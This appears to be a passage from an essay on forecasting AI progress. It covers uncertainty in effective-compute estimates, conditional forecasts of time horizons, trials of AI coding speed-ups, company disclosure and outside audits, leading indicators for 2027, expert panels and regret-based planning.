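The inputs to a projection can differ greatly in uncertainty, as the growth of effective compute shows. Genewein and colleagues estimate this growth by multiplying yearly growth factors for hardware (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithms (3), and they warn that the uncertainties compound. If the hardware figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7, total growth would be between about 10-fold and 13-fold a year. The algorithm figure is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50, which would make total growth anything from about 4-fold to 190-fold a year.

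Most of that range comes from uncertainty about k, which measures how much a model's capability rises with training compute when the training method stays the same. The paper estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Companies could narrow the range by training more families in which only the size of the model varies. This would probably improve forecasts of effective compute more than measuring chip prices more precisely.

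AI forecasters do sensitivity analysis fairly well. METR's original paper showed how far its date moves with each input, and the AI Futures Model lets readers change the parameter that can move its date from 2028 to 2050. But changing one input at a time can still mislead. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 simulation, the required horizon mattered much less on the superexponential curve than on the exponential one, so an analyst who tested it on only one curve would have misjudged its importance on the other.

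### Allowing for the chance that every model is wrong

Sensitivity analysis and averaging cover only the inputs and curves someone has thought of. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses the term "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold. An event the model can't produce has zero probability there, however likely it is in reality. For example, the models many central banks used before the 2007–08 financial crisis had no financial sector, so a banking collapse could hardly occur in them.

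Thompson and Smith separate weather-like tasks from climate-like ones. A weather model makes a forecast every six hours for years, so its users learn how often its forecasts fail and how far ahead. In a climate-like task, the model goes out of use long before the date it forecasts, so nobody can collect such a record. Forecasting METR's next few results is close to a weather-like task, but a forecast for 2035 is climate-like, since the AI Futures Project has already replaced its main model once in less than a year.

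For climate-like tasks, they recommend stating the model's range and, separately, the chance that the truth lies outside it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Climate models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged that the actual temperature had about a one-third chance of falling outside that range, rather than 10%.

A forecaster can do the same by giving the model a weight of 73% and reserving 27% for outcomes outside its range. The model's 90% range then has a probability of about 66% (0.73 × 90%). No formula gives the size of the reserve. It should presumably be larger for AI than for temperature, because the way companies build AI has changed within a few years, while the physics of the atmosphere will be the same in 2100.

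Some AI forecasters already make such an allowance, but usually in one direction. Cotra's 10% reserve in 2020 and Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes in 2025 both made the forecast later, and in both cases the next big surprise was evidence for an earlier date. Unless forecasters have a reason to expect errors in one direction, they should divide the allowance between earlier and later dates.

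Other forecasts make no allowance for error in the model, though this is sometimes stated. Li and colleagues state that their 90% ranges for the date of an intelligence explosion assume that the model is correct. Readers who see only the dates could easily think the ranges also account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

A large surprise should also reduce confidence in the model itself. According to Thompson and Smith, an event that the model can't reproduce invalidates its probabilities, so updating them is not enough. The research speed-up of November 2026 was a milder case, because the AI Futures Model could produce it, though with a probability below 4%. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so one such miss is weak evidence against a model, but it is still a reason to give somewhat less weight to the new date from the same model.

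## What besides better curves would let forecasters look further ahead?

Forecasters could look further ahead by predicting AI progress from inputs such as computing power instead of from the passage of time, and by separately testing each step that leads from better AI to faster research. AI companies hold most of the data for those tests. Even with that data, forecasters couldn't reliably date developments in the 2030s, but some decisions need only a rough idea of the odds.

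### Predicting capability from computing power

A conditional forecast estimates AI's capability from inputs such as spending, while a trend line estimates it from the date alone. If spending slows, a forecaster can use the conditional forecast to recalculate when AI will reach a given capability.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

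Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Y is the time horizon, C the computing power used to train a model, A the efficiency of algorithms and E the computing power used for experiments. The equation for A is Jones's growth equation with experiments in place of researchers. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research computing, the model reduces to

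growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here s is the percentage rise in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The paper puts s at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. If it only doubles each year, half as much growth on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

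Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only the size of the training run varies. A single value of s explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The largest models fell slightly below the line, so returns may be diminishing.

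They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it was seven years later than on the simple trend, because models reach any given horizon later at that success rate and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

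Those dates are already outdated, because horizons now double about twice as fast as the paper assumed. But we can use the same method with the new rate. In the next table, the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, and computing power grows half as fast from January 2028.

| 50% horizon | No slowdown | Growth halves in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | September 2027 | none |
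| One year | autumn 2028 | mid-2029 | 9 months |
| Ten years | autumn 2029 | mid-2031 | 21 months |

If progress slows to half speed, each remaining month of progress takes two months, so the delay equals the time that would have remained without the slowdown. A spending slowdown therefore has little effect on forecasts for 2027 but a large effect on forecasts for the 2030s.

The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, so it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If the model included human researchers, halving the growth of computing power would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change the result much more.

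### When the forecast of inputs is wrong

A conditional forecast is only as good as its inputs. If the slowdown in the table began in 2029 instead of 2028, the one-year horizon would arrive on time and the ten-year horizon would be 9 months late instead of 21.

Spending depends on revenue, which has not grown at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth can speed up even if neither company's growth does. If a company growing tenfold a year starts with a fifth of the revenue and the rest grows 3.5-fold, total revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third. A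 forecaster who took OpenAI's plans as typical of the industry would have missed the acceleration.

Revenue also depends on how useful AI is, so a forecast of computing power that is meant to help predict AI relies partly on a prediction of AI.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking questions whose answers depend on fewer future developments. Genewein and colleagues suppose that spending stops growing, while better chips and algorithms keep cutting the cost of a fixed AI workload by three-quarters each year. Work that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models never improved.

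But this assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate after spending levels off. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, from better chips, algorithms would also improve only about 1.5-fold a year. If the same holds for the cost of running models, the $1 billion workload would still cost about $370,000 after ten years. The two answers differ nearly 400-fold because of different assumptions about how much algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power, which can be tested.

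### Trials of how much AI speeds up work

Forecasts in which AI accelerates its own development depend on three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: better models speed up coding, faster coding speeds up research as a whole, and faster research produces better models.

Controlled trials can test whether better models speed up coding. In one that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 experienced open-source developers list their tasks in advance, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The ten developers from METR's earlier trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both 95% confidence intervals included no effect.

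METR considers the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time for half of all tasks by 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 30%, but if developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show only 20%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

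The problem gets worse as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### What companies' own records could show

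The step from faster coding to faster research is easier to study inside a company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's original time-horizon paper, used a standard economic model to calculate what this implies for research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times what it was.

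The answer hardly depends on whether code can replace other research work, because people adjust how they spend their time.

| Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up per hour of coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 23 times | 2.75 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 2.83 times |
| 95% | 4.2 times | 3.07 times |

The estimate's weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask it for programs they would not have bothered to write. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's overall guess is 2.5, and others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the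 new code they use.

Staff surveys are a weaker substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that a survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

Even a perfect survey of how much AI speeds up staff would not show how much it speeds up overall progress. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a speed-up about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that estimate. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 and computing power stays fixed, as Greenblatt has suggested, a fourfold speed-up would already double progress, and a fortyfold one would make it 7.6 times as fast. Randomly giving researchers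 different computing budgets, as Ho and Whitfill proposed, would directly test how staff speed-up affects overall progress. The Redwood essay expects that credible measurements of the speed-up would also change the views of people who doubt that AI will become highly capable within ten years.

### Disclosure and outside access

Companies already collect some of the most useful figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) proposes a set of metrics and picks out a few that are relatively easy to report, including the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. Chan and colleagues want companies to separate spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI that does research. With several years of these figures, forecasters could estimate, rather than mostly guess, how well AI labour replaces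 staff and experiments. Chan and colleagues also say that current reporting rules don't cover AI research inside companies well enough.

Voluntary summaries can leave out what a forecaster most needs. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in research but put it below a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version included a central estimate just below 2 and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An estimate of 1.9 would be consistent with both versions, but only the private one showed how close the speed-up was to the threshold of 2.

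Outsiders with access to an AI company can check whether its public figures match its internal ones. They can also check whether released models give a fair picture of progress, since the company may keep its best models internal for months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them.

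A company that grants access still keeps much of the control. At Anthropic, METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but could not publish that evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged it could lose future access by criticising redactions. METR took no payment for the work. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back, and regular visits would produce a series of comparable measurements instead of one.

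### A test for 2027

Evidence changes minds most when people say beforehand what they expect to see. A good leading indicator is a measurement that will be available soon and for which rival models predict different values.

Suppose one side thinks AI's own research will at least sustain the current pace of progress, and the other expects progress to return to the slower pace of 2019–2025. They could write down the following predictions now.

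| Indicator | Current pace continues | Slower pace returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on METR's November 2026 tasks, end of 2027 | about 360 hours | about 100 hours |
| Speed-up of coding at AI companies, end of 2027 | 11 times | 3 times |
| Share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude, mid-2027 | more than half | less than half |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful, end of 2027 | many | few or none |

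The horizons are calculated with doubling times of 3.6 months and seven months. For coding, the faster prediction extends Lifland and colleagues' simple model from August with Kokotajlo's inputs. The slower one uses the same growth rate but starts from 1.2 instead of 2, because 1.2 is the top of the range in METR's trials. The faster prediction for Claude is an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that Mowshowitz quotes. The last row is a test of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had no successes on it in November 2026, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that this didn't surprise him.

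How much a result should change someone's mind depends on its precision. Suppose both sides' predictions for the time horizon have a typical error of one doubling, and METR measures 300 hours. That result is about three times as likely if the current pace continues, so someone who gave that a 50% chance should raise it to 76%. If the typical error were half a doubling, they should raise it to 99%. Testing models on more long tasks could therefore do more to resolve the disagreement than another year of debate about curves.

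The RAND report on forecasting AI, by Sarma and colleagues, recommends that governments set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. This is a sensible trigger for planning but a poor test of the two views above. AI would reach a horizon of 80 hours, or two weeks of work, in May 2027 at the current pace and in October at the slower one, so both sides expect it within the year.

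The two sides also have to agree on who takes the measurement and what counts as passing. Anthropic set its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in advance, but this didn't prevent disagreement. In November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the same evidence showed it already had.

### What panels and rival forecasters have found

Organisers can also bring together people who disagree and try to find out why. The oldest method is the Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used one to ask which questions and methods forecasters should work on. The experts favoured a wide variety of methods, which is reasonable advice but leaves open which ones work.

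Tournaments also score forecasts against outcomes. Metaculus and the AI Index, which tracks data on AI, ran one from December 2018 to December 2019, with 100 questions that interviews had suggested would be useful to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions with known answers. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Many questions were still open when that average was calculated, and those that close first tend to be about the near future.

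To investigate the reasons for a disagreement, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters in 2025 whether AI progress would triple in speed. They defined tripling as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. METR (2025) reports the median answers.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
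|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. That is true of the gap between the two groups' medians, but nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. Success on these projects would hardly change the experts' forecasts, perhaps because they already expected it. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long problems of RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

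The experts and superforecasters in the pilot also had a disagreement that no result on the list would settle. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%. The superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up didn't close the gap. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such events. Better forecasts of AI research would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement, which is about what happens afterwards. The exact medians mean little, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to some questions differed by factors of about a thousand.

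An adversarial collaboration goes further, since the people who disagree design the test together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion neither group had moved much. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the gap between them, but one of the best was expected to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

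This result is discouraging for long-range forecasting, but useful. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Averaging the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% would hide their different views of how the world responds to powerful AI.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

Some planners try to plan without a forecast of the date. In scenario analysis, they describe several different futures and ask how each plan would do in them. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In robust decision-making, planners use a computer to test each plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions and find the conditions under which it fails.

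In an example with invented costs, a government can wait for proof that AI is automating its own research, prepare now and act if certain triggers are met, or impose strict controls at once. A plan's "regret" is how much more it costs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Cost if AI research is automated soon | Cost if it isn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
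| Prepare | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Strict controls | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Preparing is never the best plan in hindsight, but it is never far from the best, so it has the smallest regret.

The obvious objection is that this approach still depends on judgments of likelihood. Somebody chose these two futures and left out countless others, presumably because they seemed too unlikely. If we ignore probability, a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify almost any expense. A planner who refuses to say whether fast automation has a 1% or a 60% chance is also withholding something the government needs to know.

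We can answer this objection by working backwards from the decision to the probability. With these costs, preparing has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast automation is between 4% and 73%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can therefore support the same plan. The government only has to rule out chances below 4% or above 73%, which is much easier than agreeing on a number.

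It works best for cheap preparations, such as collecting data on AI research or training staff who can assess it. If preparing for a danger that never came cost 15 instead of 3, it would be worth doing only if the chance of the danger were above about 18%. Someone who put the chance at 8%, as the superforecasters did in METR's pilot, would then wait, while someone who put it at 20%, as the experts did, would prepare.
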